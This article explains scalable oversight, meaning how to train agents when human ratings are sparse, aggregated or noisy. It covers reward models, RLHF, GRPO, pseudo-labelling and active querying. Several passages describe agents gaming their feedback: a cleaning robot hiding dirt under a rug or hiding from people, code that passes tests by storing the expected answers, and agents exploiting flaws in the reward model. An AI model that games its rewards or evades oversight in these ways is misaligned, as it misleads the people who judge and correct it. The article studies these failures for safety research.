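# Scalable oversight: training agents when human feedback is limited, aggregated or noisy

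## What problem does limited oversight pose for training?

Scalable oversight is the problem of training an artificial agent when judging its performance takes people a lot of time or money. Agents learn from many attempts, and each attempt needs some signal of how well it went. A computer can easily check who won a game of chess, but a person has to look closely to judge whether an office is well kept or a piece of software is sound, and nobody has time to do that for every attempt. The agent then has to learn from a few judgements, from judgements that each cover a lot of behaviour, or from quick judgements that are often wrong.

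### The office-cleaning robot

The term "scalable oversight" comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which lists five ways a machine-learning system can cause accidents. Some arise because the designer specified the wrong objective, others because the system does damage while it is still learning or meets conditions it never trained on. The scalable oversight problem arises when the designer knows the right objective, or can at least evaluate it, for example by asking a person, but doing so often is impractical. The system then has to extrapolate from a small sample of judgements, and may do so badly.

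Amodei and colleagues use the example of an imaginary robot that cleans an office. The designer wants it to maximise roughly how happy the user would be after inspecting the office in detail for a few hours. This is the true objective, meaning the judgement a careful evaluator would give with enough time and information. Suppose an inspection takes three hours and the robot needs 10,000 attempts to learn. Inspecting every attempt would take 30,000 hours, or about fifteen years of full-time work for one person. Training therefore has to use a proxy, a more easily obtained signal that stands in for the true objective. Amodei and colleagues suggest two proxies, which are whether the user seems happy on seeing the office and whether there is visible dirt on the floor.

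The proxy and the true objective often agree, since a mopped floor does well on both, but they can differ. A robot may knock over a vase because that is the quickest route across the room, and a dirt check does not detect this. It may also cover a mess with something opaque, or hide when people are around so that they cannot tell it about new messes. A few hours of inspection would probably expose all of this, but the brief dirt check rewards it, and an agent that learns by trial and error repeats whatever brought reward.

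In another example from the same paper, the robot should throw away stray candy wrappers but put aside stray cellphones. The floor looks equally clean if it throws away both. Asking people whether they have lost anything would reveal the mistake, but they will not tolerate being asked after every object, so the robot has to learn the distinction from a few answers.

### How an agent learns from reward

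Reinforcement learning is the usual way to train an agent from signals of this kind. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains it with a thermostat that should keep a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature, and the action is to switch the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, and it starts out more or less random. One complete run of states and actions is called an episode, or trajectory. Over many episodes, the policy becomes more likely to switch the heater on when the room is cold, because doing so has earned more reward.

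The goal of training is to find the policy that maximizes the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as the same reward received immediately.

The thermostat is easy to train because a thermometer supplies the reward at every step. For the cleaning robot, the state is the condition of the office, the actions are the robot's movements, and an episode might be one night's work, but no comparable instrument supplies the reward.

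In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed learning the reward function from human feedback. People rate some of the agent's behaviour, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict how they would rate the rest. The agent then trains against these predictions. People no longer have to rate every interaction, which matters because deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with neural networks) can take weeks of play to master a single Atari game. They also don't have to know how to do the task themselves. The proposal assumes that for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption has exceptions.

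### Preferences, automatic checks and groups of attempts

With language models the method goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. One prompt and one response make up an episode. People usually compare two responses and choose the better one, and the Bradley-Terry model turns such choices into scores. If the reward model gives response A the score a and response B the score b, the probability that a person prefers A is

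P(A over B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)).

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability that the person chooses A is e² / (e² + e¹), or about 0.73. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same probability because only the difference matters. Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of three points gives about 0.95. During training, the reward model receives a penalty of −log P for each recorded choice, where P is the probability it gave to that choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. If they chose B, training pushes the two scores closer together or reverses their order.

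InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe ChatGPT followed, used a reward model to stretch limited human feedback. Lambert reports that its developers trained the reward model on comparisons for 33,000 prompts, then ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts, with the reward model scoring the responses. Because the reward model is only a proxy for human judgment, the usual recipe also penalises the language model for moving too far from its starting point.

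For some tasks, a program can check the agent's output. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a verifier, which accepts or rejects that output. In one of Lambert's examples, the agent must sum all primes below 20, and the verifier gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is 77. In another, the agent must write a function for the Fibonacci numbers, and the reward is 1 if the function returns 0, 1 and 55 for inputs 0, 1 and 10. Lambert's team, which coined the term RLVR, first planned to call these "ground truth" rewards, but changed the name because a test can verify many different solutions when there is no single true answer. Passing the test doesn't guarantee that a solution is correct, since a program that only stored the three Fibonacci values would also pass.

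Many RLVR systems train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model answers the same question several times, and each answer's reward counts only relative to the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If a model makes four attempts at one problem and only one is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The correct attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and each of the others gets −0.58. Training then makes the correct attempt more likely and the other three less likely. The other common convention divides by the number of attempts minus one when computing the variance, which gives a standard deviation of 0.5 and advantages of 1.5 and −0.5. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the choice of convention affects the estimate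 and that a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.

That constant prevents division by zero when all four attempts get the same reward. Every advantage is then zero, so the model learns nothing from the problem, whether its attempts were all right or all wrong. Lambert describes developers who therefore keep only problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to groups in which nearly all attempts get the same reward. For example, one correct answer among sixteen gets an advantage of 3.87. Some researchers therefore drop the division, though this gives less weight to hard problems that the model has only just begun to solve.

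GRPO needs many ratings. *DeepSeekMath* used about 144,000 questions and 64 attempts at each, so a single pass would produce some 9.2 million answers to score. A reward model scored the answers, and no plausible staff of human readers could have scored that many.

### Three shortages

Limited oversight can mean at least three things, and they call for different remedies.

Ratings may be few. Suppose the user inspects the office thoroughly on ten nights out of a thousand and judges it correctly each time. On the other 990 nights, the robot cleans and observes the results of its movements but receives no rating. An ordinary learning algorithm would have to discard the data from those nights.

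Ratings may also cover many actions at once. Suppose the user inspects the robot's work every morning but gives one mark for the whole night. If the robot mopped well but threw away a phone, it might get four out of ten, and it couldn't tell from that mark alone which of its several thousand movements to change. Working that out is known as credit assignment, and Leike and colleagues compare it to asking which moves in a game of Go led to the win.

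Language models face the same difficulty. In the basic version of GRPO, every token (a word or fragment of a word) in a response gets the same advantage, so even a mistaken step in a correct solution gets an advantage of 1.73. This is outcome supervision, which gives one judgement on a whole episode. *DeepSeekMath* also tried process supervision, which scores each step, but that requires a way to judge each step.

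Ratings may also be wrong. A user who slept badly might give a spotless office a low rating, whatever the robot did. Errors like this tend to average out over many ratings. But a user who only glances at the floor will give a high rating to an office with dirt under the rug. The robot can learn to hide dirt there, and more ratings based on the same quick glance will not reveal it.

Wrong ratings harm training in the four-attempt example. If the verifier rejects the one correct answer, all the rewards are zero and the model learns nothing from that answer. If it accepts a wrong answer alongside the correct one, both get an advantage of 1, and training reinforces them equally.

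A designer can partly choose whether feedback is scarce or unreliable. In thirty hours, a user can do ten thorough inspections or 1,800 one-minute checks, which are less reliable. Which option teaches the robot more depends on the kinds of errors the user makes in the quick checks.

Amodei and colleagues proposed three approaches. In semi-supervised reinforcement learning, the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of steps or episodes and must also learn from the rest. In distant supervision, the agent receives information about its decisions in aggregate, or noisy hints, instead of a rating for each decision. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a top-level agent learns from sparse rewards, delegates the details to sub-agents and provides their rewards.

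### Two meanings of "scalable oversight"

In the 2016 paper, the evaluator's time limits oversight. The user can judge how clean the office is but cannot do so every night. Researchers now use "scalable oversight" mainly for a different problem, in which the evaluator may be unable to judge the work because the system knows more or can do more than the evaluator.

In 2018, Leike and colleagues wanted to train agents on tasks too complex for people to evaluate directly. They suggested that an agent trained on easier tasks could help the user evaluate the next agent, a scheme they called recursive reward modelling. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defined scalable oversight as the problem of "supervising systems that potentially outperform us" on most of the relevant skills, and cited the 2016 paper for the term.

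A year later, the survey *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) used "Scalable Oversight" as the heading for a family of methods that includes recursive reward modelling, debate and amplification. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers before a judge. Amplification builds the answer to a hard question out of answers to easier ones. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the whole field as the design of protocols that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) credits that idea to Amodei and colleagues, although they described the problem as one of expense.

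Whether evaluators lack time or ability matters for training. If they lack only time, their careful ratings are correct, and an algorithm can treat them as the truth and extend them to many unrated attempts. If they lack ability, even their careful ratings may be wrong, and giving the same evaluators a bigger budget won't necessarily fix them. Training has to cope with both problems, which often occur together.

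In an experiment by Bowman and colleagues, participants answered multiple-choice questions with the help of an unreliable chatbot. One set of questions came from specialised exams and required knowledge the participants lacked. The other set was about stories of about 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had five minutes, so they lacked only time. With the chatbot, they scored about 10 percentage points higher than the chatbot alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. The experiment was small, with 100 questions per task and four participants in each analysis, after the researchers had excluded one person from each group who outdid the model unaided.

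Software poses both difficulties on a larger scale. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) points out that reviewing a complete system is costly and takes considerable expertise. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that the volume of AI output is the more immediate threat. If they are right, people will run out of time to check what AI systems produce well before they lose the ability to understand it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and Bodkin and colleagues found that in leading open-source AI projects, output had grown while reviewers' comments per line had fallen. However, a drop in comments does not necessarily mean worse review, and open-source projects may not be representative of companies.

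## How can an agent learn from attempts that nobody has rated?

In semi-supervised reinforcement learning, the agent sees the rewards for only a few of its episodes but has to perform well on all of them. The name comes from semi-supervised learning, where, for example, an image classifier learns from a few labeled pictures and many unlabeled ones. People may rate episodes at random, or the agent may be able to request the ratings it would learn most from. The random version isolates the value of unrated attempts, because the agent can't choose which ones people rate.

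The simplest approach is to discard the unrated episodes. Suppose the office-cleaning robot needs 10,000 rated nights to learn its job and the user inspects one night in ten. The robot then has to clean for 100,000 nights instead of 10,000, and the user saves no time because they still have to do 10,000 inspections. Amodei and colleagues treat this approach as the baseline to beat. They want an agent that learns almost as quickly as if somebody had rated every episode.

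### What an unrated attempt can teach

The robot's record of an unrated night is complete except for the rating, which a reward model trained on the rated nights can predict. Uncertain predictions should count for less. For example, if the user has rated many nights in the kitchen but none in the server room, a predicted rating for the server room should count for little.

Unrated nights also show how the environment responds to the robot. Many algorithms estimate the value of a state, which is the discounted reward the agent can expect from there on. After a step from state s to state s′ that earns reward r, they move the estimate for s towards r + γV(s′), where γ is the discount factor. Suppose the robot has learned from rated nights that a full bucket is worth 10, and on an unrated night it discovers a tap that fills the bucket in one step. If γ = 0.9 and the step itself earns no reward,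 the robot can work out without a rating for that night that standing at the tap with an empty bucket is worth 9. The same records can train a model of the office, which the robot can use to try out plans without moving.

Finally, the robot can use easily obtained signals that it observes often, once it knows how far to trust them. Amodei and colleagues sketch a chain of such proxies for the detailed inspection. Asking the user "is the room clean?" takes only seconds, and checking for visible dirt is easier still because the robot can do it alone.

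Say that over a thousand nights, the user answers the question on a hundred and makes a detailed inspection on ten of those hundred. The ten inspections show how well the user's answer predicts the detailed verdict. The hundred answers show how well the camera's dirt reading predicts the user's answer. The camera can then score all thousand nights.

Errors can build up along the chain. Suppose the answer matches the inspection on 90% of nights and the camera matches the answer on 90%. The camera then matches the inspection on 82% of nights if the two kinds of error are independent, and on only 80% if they never coincide. The robot also has to learn when each proxy is reliable. Visible dirt is a poor guide on nights when the robot has moved the rug. If it moves the rug one night in twenty, there is about a 60% chance that ten randomly timed inspections will all miss those nights. The robot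 can learn from an inspection on one of those nights not to rely on the camera whenever the rug has moved.

Amodei and colleagues argue that a reliable but rare true reward may even encourage the agent to be open. If a cleaning robot hides a mess under the rug, the user's reaction no longer matches the real reward, so the robot loses an easy source of feedback. This works only if the detailed inspection would find the mess and the agent plans far enough ahead to value good feedback.

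### Experiments on robots and games

As a first test, Amodei and colleagues suggested simple control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart. The agent would see its reward on only a random 10% of episodes, and researchers would check whether it learned nearly as quickly as it would if it saw the reward on every episode. They suggested trying Atari games next, then tasks with more complex rewards.

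A year later, Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on simulated robotics tasks and Atari games without showing them the tasks' actual rewards (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, 2017). Three processes ran at the same time. The agent acted and trained on the rewards that a reward model predicted. The software picked pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour, and a person chose the better clip, called a tie or declined to compare. The reward model trained on all the comparisons collected so far.

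The reward model used the Bradley-Terry formula and scored each clip by adding up the predicted rewards at each moment in it. From people's comparisons of clips, the model learned a reward for single moments, which it could apply to behaviour that nobody had watched. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because raters make mistakes even when one clip is plainly better.

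On eight robotics tasks, the agents learned from 700 human comparisons per task, or 35 to 58 minutes of work at three to five seconds each. All the experiments with real people took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time, which was enough for the agents to learn most of the tasks. On some tasks, human feedback produced better results than the true reward. A simulated robot also learned to do a backflip from about an hour of feedback, although it is unclear how to write a reward function for a backflip. People rated less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environments, or about 0.1% according to the conference abstract by Christiano and colleagues. However, people had to keep giving feedback during training, partly because agents otherwise exploited weaknesses in the reward model.

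Christiano and colleagues could ask for a comparison at any point in training. But often people can rate an agent only in certain places, such as a laboratory, while the agent has to work elsewhere too. Finn, Yu and colleagues (2016) studied this case in *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning*. Their robots received a reward in "labelled" settings and none in "unlabelled" ones, which were usually harder. In one task, a cheetah-like robot received a reward while learning to jump a 0.2-metre wall, then had to learn to clear a 0.5-metre wall without a reward.

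The S3G method first trains a policy in the labelled settings and records its attempts as demonstrations of the task. It assumes that the policy produced each attempt with probability e^R / Z, where R is the attempt's total reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. It then searches for the reward function that makes the recorded attempts most probable. A second policy practises in the unlabelled settings, and its unrated attempts help to estimate Z. In effect, the reward function learns to score the recordings above the second policy's current attempts. The second policy trains on that reward and makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats.

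Finn and colleagues measured success over a range of conditions that included both kinds of setting:

| Task | Trained only where reward was visible | S3G | True reward visible everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering around an obstacle | 65% | 79% | 36% |
| Reaching with an arm of varying mass | 75% | 98% | 80% |
| Reaching a target seen in an image | 69% | 92% | 100% |
| Jumping a wall | 56% | 79% | 86% |

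S3G beat the standard policy on every task. Ordinary reward prediction, which fits a reward model to the labelled settings alone and trains the agent on its predictions elsewhere, was much less dependable, succeeding 29% of the time on the obstacle task and 60% with the varying arm. Both rates were lower than those of the policy that never practised in the unlabelled settings, so unrated attempts can do harm when the reward model has to judge conditions unlike those it learned from. On two tasks, S3G also beat training on the true reward. Finn and colleagues suggest that the learned reward gave better guidance along the way, which can matter when an agent has only a few hundred attempts. Ratings were not especially scarce in these experiments, since between 16% and 45% of the attempts that went into S3G came from labelled settings.

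In a third variant, the agent has only recorded attempts and cannot make new ones. Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020), in *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*, used about 8,000 recorded episodes for each of four tasks, such as stacking a banana or putting an object in a box with a simulated robot arm. In one condition, the reward model received 181 to 371 episodes marked as successful, without any indication of when the success occurred. The researchers began with crude labels, setting the reward to one after a certain moment in each episode marked as successful and to zero everywhere else, although some of the unmarked episodes were also successes. To correct the labels, they split the data in two, trained a model on each half, and used each model to relabel the other half.

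In the other condition, the reward model was trained on annotations for every time step, but from only 16 to 47 episodes. Adding the unrated episodes as presumed failures produced policies that came close to those trained on the true reward, while using the annotated episodes alone gave uneven results. Eight times as many annotations made little difference when the method also used unrated episodes. For comparison, a policy that imitated the successful episodes reached between a third and two thirds of the score achieved with true rewards.

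Konyushkova and colleagues needed more labels than those numbers show, because they also annotated 59 to 101 episodes per task to choose between reward models. For the object-insertion task, they used 16 annotated episodes for training and 101 for this choice. The result also depended on the learning algorithm. A second algorithm made progress with the true reward but failed completely with the learned one.

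None of these experiments hid the reward on a random 90% of episodes, as the 2016 proposal had suggested. Christiano and colleagues used far less feedback than that, but it consisted of comparisons between clips that the software chose. Finn and colleagues provided ratings in some settings but not others. Konyushkova and colleagues drew their labelled episodes from the successes, which requires knowing which episodes succeeded, and took the labels from the simulator instead of from people. Together, the experiments make it likely that agents can learn from unrated attempts when success is easy to recognise in a clip or a camera image. They provide less evidence about learning speed, and little about goals that take hours to evaluate.

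### Pseudo-labels for language models

When a language model trains on maths problems, a verifier compares its attempts with the correct answer, called a label. If a question has no label, the model can produce a substitute, called a pseudo-label. In majority voting, the model answers the question several times and the most common answer counts as correct. Other methods use no substitute answer and give higher rewards to responses in which the model was more confident, for example because it put most of its probability on a few possible next words.

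This works surprisingly well at first. In *TRAPO* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), the best such method raised a model's average score on six sets of maths problems from 19.0% to 38.3% without any labels. When a model gives the correct answer more often than any single wrong answer, the vote picks the correct one and training makes it more frequent. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) describes this as sharpening the distribution of answers the model started with.

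The same mechanism can entrench mistakes. Suppose a model answers a question eight times, giving 42 five times and 36 three times, and 36 is correct. The vote rewards 42, so under the GRPO formula each wrong attempt gets an advantage of 0.77 and each correct one gets −1.29. Training then makes 42 more common and 36 rarer. In the next round, seven of eight attempts might give 42. Once all eight agree, every advantage is zero, and training on this question can no longer correct the error. Confidence rewards have a similar flaw, because a model can become more certain without becoming more accurate.

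Training on such signals alone often ends in collapse, where performance falls steeply after early gains. When Yang and colleagues tried it with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, performance collapsed within tens of training steps. But *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* reports that small training sets prevent collapse, and that even incorrect majority votes can improve a model's reasoning.

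A few real labels can anchor training because they don't depend on the model's own answers. A confident wrong answer to a labelled question gets no reward. Mixing labelled and unlabelled questions is not enough, though, because the model can still reinforce its own errors on the unlabelled ones. With 1,000 labelled questions, Yang and colleagues' model scored 39.4%. Adding 3,000 unlabelled questions changed the score to between 39.2% and 40.0%, depending on how they rewarded the model.

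Yang and colleagues' method, TraPO, therefore uses the labelled questions to decide which pseudo-labels to trust. For each question, it tracks how often the model's attempts match the correct answer, or the majority answer if there is no label, as training proceeds. It compares the shape of each unlabelled question's curve with that of the average labelled curve. If the labelled average rises from 0.2 to 0.4 to 0.6, an unlabelled question that goes from 0.3 to 0.5 to 0.7 has a similarity of almost 1, while one that falls from 0.7 to 0.5 to 0.3 has a similarity of 0.76. After a warm-up on labelled questions alone, TraPO adds only the most similar unlabelled questions to training.

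In *GeoMin*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that under this rule TraPO used only 12.3% of the unlabelled questions whose majority answer was correct, because progress on a single question is often uneven even when the answer is right. GeoMin instead uses the long lists of numbers with which a language model internally represents the text so far. During training, the lists for correct and incorrect solutions come to point in different directions, and GeoMin learns these two directions from labelled questions. It then accepts a pseudo-label if the solutions behind the majority answer lie near the "correct" direction and the rest lie near the "incorrect" one. GeoMin used 88.5% of the questions whose majority answer was correct, and 89.5% of the pseudo-labels it accepted were right.

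Both teams report that training with about a tenth of the labels can work as well as, or better than, training with all of them. The scores below are averages over six sets of maths problems. The columns differ in model and training data, so scores should only be compared within a column.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Yang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base, Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 19.0% | 29.5% |
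| Pseudo-labels only, best method | 38.3% | 42.7% |
| About 10% of the labels, no unlabelled questions | 43.1% | 46.2% |
| About 10% of the labels plus unlabelled questions, TraPO | 45.6% | 43.8% |
| About 10% of the labels plus unlabelled questions, GeoMin | – | 47.9% |
| All the labels | 45.5% | 46.7% |

In the first experiment, TraPO used 4,000 labelled and 12,000 unlabelled questions, while full supervision used 45,000 labelled ones. TraPO's 0.1-point lead over full supervision is effectively a tie. *TRAPO* also claims in its summary that the method leads on every set of problems, but the paper's own figures show it slightly behind on two, scoring 24.3% against 25.1% on the 2024 AIME competition and 60.0% against 62.0% on AMC problems.

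TraPO no longer matched full supervision in the second experiment, finishing 2.9 points below it and only 0.6 points above majority voting with the same labels. GeoMin beat full supervision by 1.2 points on maths and came within half a point of it on three tests of general reasoning. Largely the same researchers, at Zhejiang University and Ant Group, developed both methods, so a replication by another group would be valuable.

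### How much the unrated attempts contributed

The third row of the table matters most for judging these results. Most of the saving came from these models needing few labels to begin with. In the first experiment, 4,000 labels without any unlabelled questions raised the model's score from 19.0% to 43.1%, which is 91% of the improvement that 45,000 labels produced. In the second, GeoMin without its unlabelled stage still reached 46.2%, half a point below full supervision. Part of that score may come from GeoMin tripling the weight of labelled questions on which correct and incorrect solutions look alike inside the model. Adding unlabelled questions raised the score by 2.5 points in one experiment and 1.7 in the other.

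A label is also more useful in mathematics than in most tasks that need human oversight, because a program can use one correct answer to check every attempt at that question, in every round of training. In GeoMin's experiments, each question got eight attempts per round. But a user's rating of one night of cleaning applies only to that night. "Ten percent of the labels" in mathematics therefore means an automatic reward for every attempt at a tenth of the questions, which is much more generous than one rating for every ten attempts.

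Majority voting also requires a program to tell whether two answers match, as it can when correct solutions to a maths problem end in the same number. Good essays rarely share even a sentence, so there is no majority among them. TraPO and GeoMin both start from such a vote, so neither works on essays unless the vote is replaced.

In *DE-Venus*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested the two methods outside mathematics. One task was to predict the right range for a loan applicant's credit limit, with 500 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled examples. On a scale where training on the labelled examples alone scores 100, TraPO scored 111 and GeoMin 114, while plain majority voting and a confidence reward both scored 97. This supports the case for filtering pseudo-labels in a field where labels are scarce. But a credit range is still a short answer that a program can compare with the correct one.

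In another of their tasks, which was closer to open-ended work, a medical assistant had to respond with empathy, and its rewards came from written scoring guides. The researchers dropped the 28% of examples on which the model's reward had not risen during training. Training on the remaining examples led to a quality score of 102.7, compared with 104.6 for the full set and 100 for the untrained model. Every example in this experiment had a reward, so it tested removing doubtful ratings rather than learning without ratings.

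A second language model can replace the vote. Shen, Tu and Wang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked a judge model whether a smaller model's reasoning was correct, and used the probability it gave to "yes" as the reward on unlabelled problems. They still checked answers on labelled problems, which made training on the judge's scores more stable. The combination improved models with fewer than a billion parameters by 5 to 10 points over answer checks alone, and a model with 6.7 billion by about 1.5. A judge could score essays in the same way, but Shen and colleagues tested the method only on mathematics. The method also needs a judge that is already good at the task, so the supervision on unlabelled problems comes from a stronger model rather than from the attempts themselves.

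For tasks without checkable answers, there is still better evidence for the older method, in which a reward model learns from people's choices. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip, which has no correct answer to match, from about an hour of comparisons that took a few seconds each. But if people needed three hours to judge each attempt, as in the office inspection, 700 comparisons of two attempts each would take 4,200 hours, or about two years of full-time work.

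## Which attempts should people rate?

An agent can learn more from a few ratings if it chooses which attempts people rate, an approach called active learning. The agent keeps an estimate of the reward function and a measure of the estimate's uncertainty. It requests the rating that should improve its policy most, updates the estimate and repeats the process. When a rating takes three hours, as in the office inspection, avoiding even one useless request justifies a lot of computation.

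### Uncertain ratings and useful ratings

*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that collects food for a person whose tastes it doesn't know. It can ask the person to rate a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn. The robot has four moves, and walls block part of the grid, so only two routes are worth considering. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the choice between them depends on how the person rates the apple and the corn.

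The simplest rule, asking about the item whose next rating is hardest to predict, can waste ratings. Suppose the person loves pears on some days and hates them on others. Under this rule, we would ask about pears, but further ratings would only confirm that the person's taste for them varies.

A better rule uses an ensemble, meaning several reward models that learn from the same ratings but start from different random settings. The robot asks about the item for which the models' predictions differ most. After a few ratings, they all predict the same average for the pear, so the robot stops asking about it and might ask about the cherry instead if the predictions for that still differ. Christiano and colleagues used this method to choose which clips people compared, but on some tasks it worked less well than choosing at random.

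Lindner and colleagues' rule is to ask the question whose answer is expected to be most informative about which policy is better. Both routes include the cherry, so its value cancels out of the comparison. Suppose the variance in the robot's beliefs about the average rating is 16 for the cherry, 4 for the corn and 1 for the apple, and the three ratings are independent. The difference between the routes then has a variance of 4 + 1 = 5. An exact rating of the cherry would leave that variance at 5, while one of the apple would reduce it to 4 and one of the corn would reduce it to 1. The robot should therefore ask about the corn, even though it is far less certain about the cherry.

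For larger problems, the method samples several reward functions that fit the ratings so far and finds a good policy for each. It then finds the two policies whose difference in return is most uncertain and selects the question that should reduce this uncertainty most. In the food example, the robot needs two ratings instead of four. In simulated driving and robot control, the method matched or outperformed earlier ones with significantly fewer questions. It needs more computation, however, because it has to retrain the candidate policies as ratings come in.

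For the same reason, the agent shouldn't ask about anything it can't avoid. Every game of chess begins from the same position, so a rating of that position can't help a player choose a move. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) tested a long corridor that forks only at the end, where just the last two states are worth a rating. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) gives an example where the fork comes early. There the agent should ask everywhere, since every reward affects the choice of branch.

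### Paying to see a reward

Krueger and colleagues studied an agent that decides at each step whether to see its reward. It earns the reward either way, but each look subtracts a fixed amount from its score. The difficulty is knowing when to stop looking. Suppose a cleaning robot has two methods, and the user approved of method A on 14 of 20 nights (70%) and method B on 12 of 20 (60%). One more rating could raise B to 13 out of 21 (62%) or lower A to 14 out of 21 (67%). A stays ahead in both cases, so a robot that considers only the next rating will conclude that the rating is worthless and stop asking, even though twenty more ratings might show that B is better.

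Krueger and colleagues' heuristic therefore estimates how many ratings in a row it would take to change which option the agent ranks highest. It compares the total cost of those ratings with the expected loss from committing to the current top option. In simulations, the heuristic never quite beat the best alternative method, but its performance held up better across different fees.

Fees also make the learning problem harder in principle. When an agent repeatedly chooses among a few options, its worst-case loss over n rounds grows as √n if it sees rewards for free, but as n^(2/3) if it must pay to see them. Ignoring constants, the loss over a million rounds is 1,000 with free rewards and 10,000 with paid ones. When two options are almost equally good, trying the worse one loses little reward, but the fee for a rating stays the same.

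In practice, an agent may have to act to get feedback, for example by switching on a camera or going to a room where a supervisor is working. The monitored Markov decision process covers these cases. An ordinary Markov decision process is the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. The monitored version adds a monitor with its own states, actions and rewards. At each step the environment produces a reward rᴱ, and the monitor either shows the agent that number or shows nothing. The monitor also produces a reward rᴹ, which is negative if monitoring is penalised. The agent should maximise the discounted sum of rᴱ + rᴹ, including the rewards it never sees.

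*Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) illustrates this with a corridor that has a small coin at the near end and a large one at the far end. The agent sees what a coin is worth only after pressing a button that turns on monitoring, and monitoring reduces its reward. The best policy is to collect the large coin with monitoring off, but the agent can't discover this without first turning monitoring on.

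In the experiments, the coins are worth 0.1 and 1, and each monitored step subtracts 0.2 from the agent's reward. If ten monitored steps are enough to see both coins, the agent loses 2 and then earns 0.9 more in every later episode, so it is ahead after three later episodes.

Many standard algorithms fail in this corridor because they explore optimistically. They assume that anything untested is excellent, try it, and lower their estimate if the reward is worse than expected. With monitoring off, the agent collects the near coin but cannot see the reward, so its estimate stays high. It keeps collecting that coin forever because both coins still look excellent and the near one takes fewer steps. It never presses the button, because pressing has a known penalty and no apparent benefit.

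Parisi and colleagues separate exploration from maximizing reward. Their agent regularly travels to whichever combination of state and action it has tried least, regardless of the reward it expects there. It learns how to get there from a signal it can always see, which is whether it has arrived. These trips become rarer over time. The researchers tried five kinds of monitor, including one that hides rewards at random and one that requires a correct sequence of actions that carry a penalty. Only their method found the best policy in the vast majority of runs for every monitor.

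### When some rewards stay hidden

Parisi and colleagues' guarantee requires every reward to be visible under some circumstances. This requirement isn't met if, for example, no supervisor ever works in the evening. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) describes the extreme case, where no reward is ever visible, as "hopeless" because any policy could be the best one.

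If only some rewards stay hidden, the agent can assume that each hidden reward is as bad as possible and aim for the best policy under that assumption. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that can go left, up or right. Up leads to gold bars and right to a snake. Left leads to either a snake or a more valuable treasure chest, but the agent can never see which. It should take the gold, even though going left may lead to the treasure.

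An agent can't tell at first whether a reward is permanently hidden or just hard to see. If it assumes the worst about unseen rewards too early, it will avoid places where a few more visits would have revealed a good one. Kazemipour and colleagues therefore alternate two kinds of episode. In "observe" episodes the agent earns a bonus for seeing rewards it has never seen, and in "optimize" episodes it assumes the worst about those it still hasn't seen. The observe episodes become less frequent as training goes on.

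They proved the first bound on how long such an agent can keep acting noticeably worse than this cautious ideal. The bound is proportional to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest non-zero chance of seeing a reward. If the monitor shows a reward only 5% of the time, the bound is 20 times as large as when it always shows the reward. The method outperformed Parisi and colleagues' algorithm on 43 of 48 test problems and matched it on the other five.

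These results come from small grids in which the agent can count its visits to every state. They also assume that the monitor shows either the true reward or nothing, whereas a human supervisor can give wrong feedback. The advice to eventually stop asking for feedback depends on rewards staying the same, because a robot that has stopped asking won't notice if the user's wishes change.

### Choosing which responses to compare

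A language model can easily produce many responses to a prompt, so the choice is usually which two to show a person. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind compared ways of choosing the pair, using a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model. Their baseline was offline RLHF, in which the starting model writes all the responses and raters compare them before the reward model and the language model are trained.

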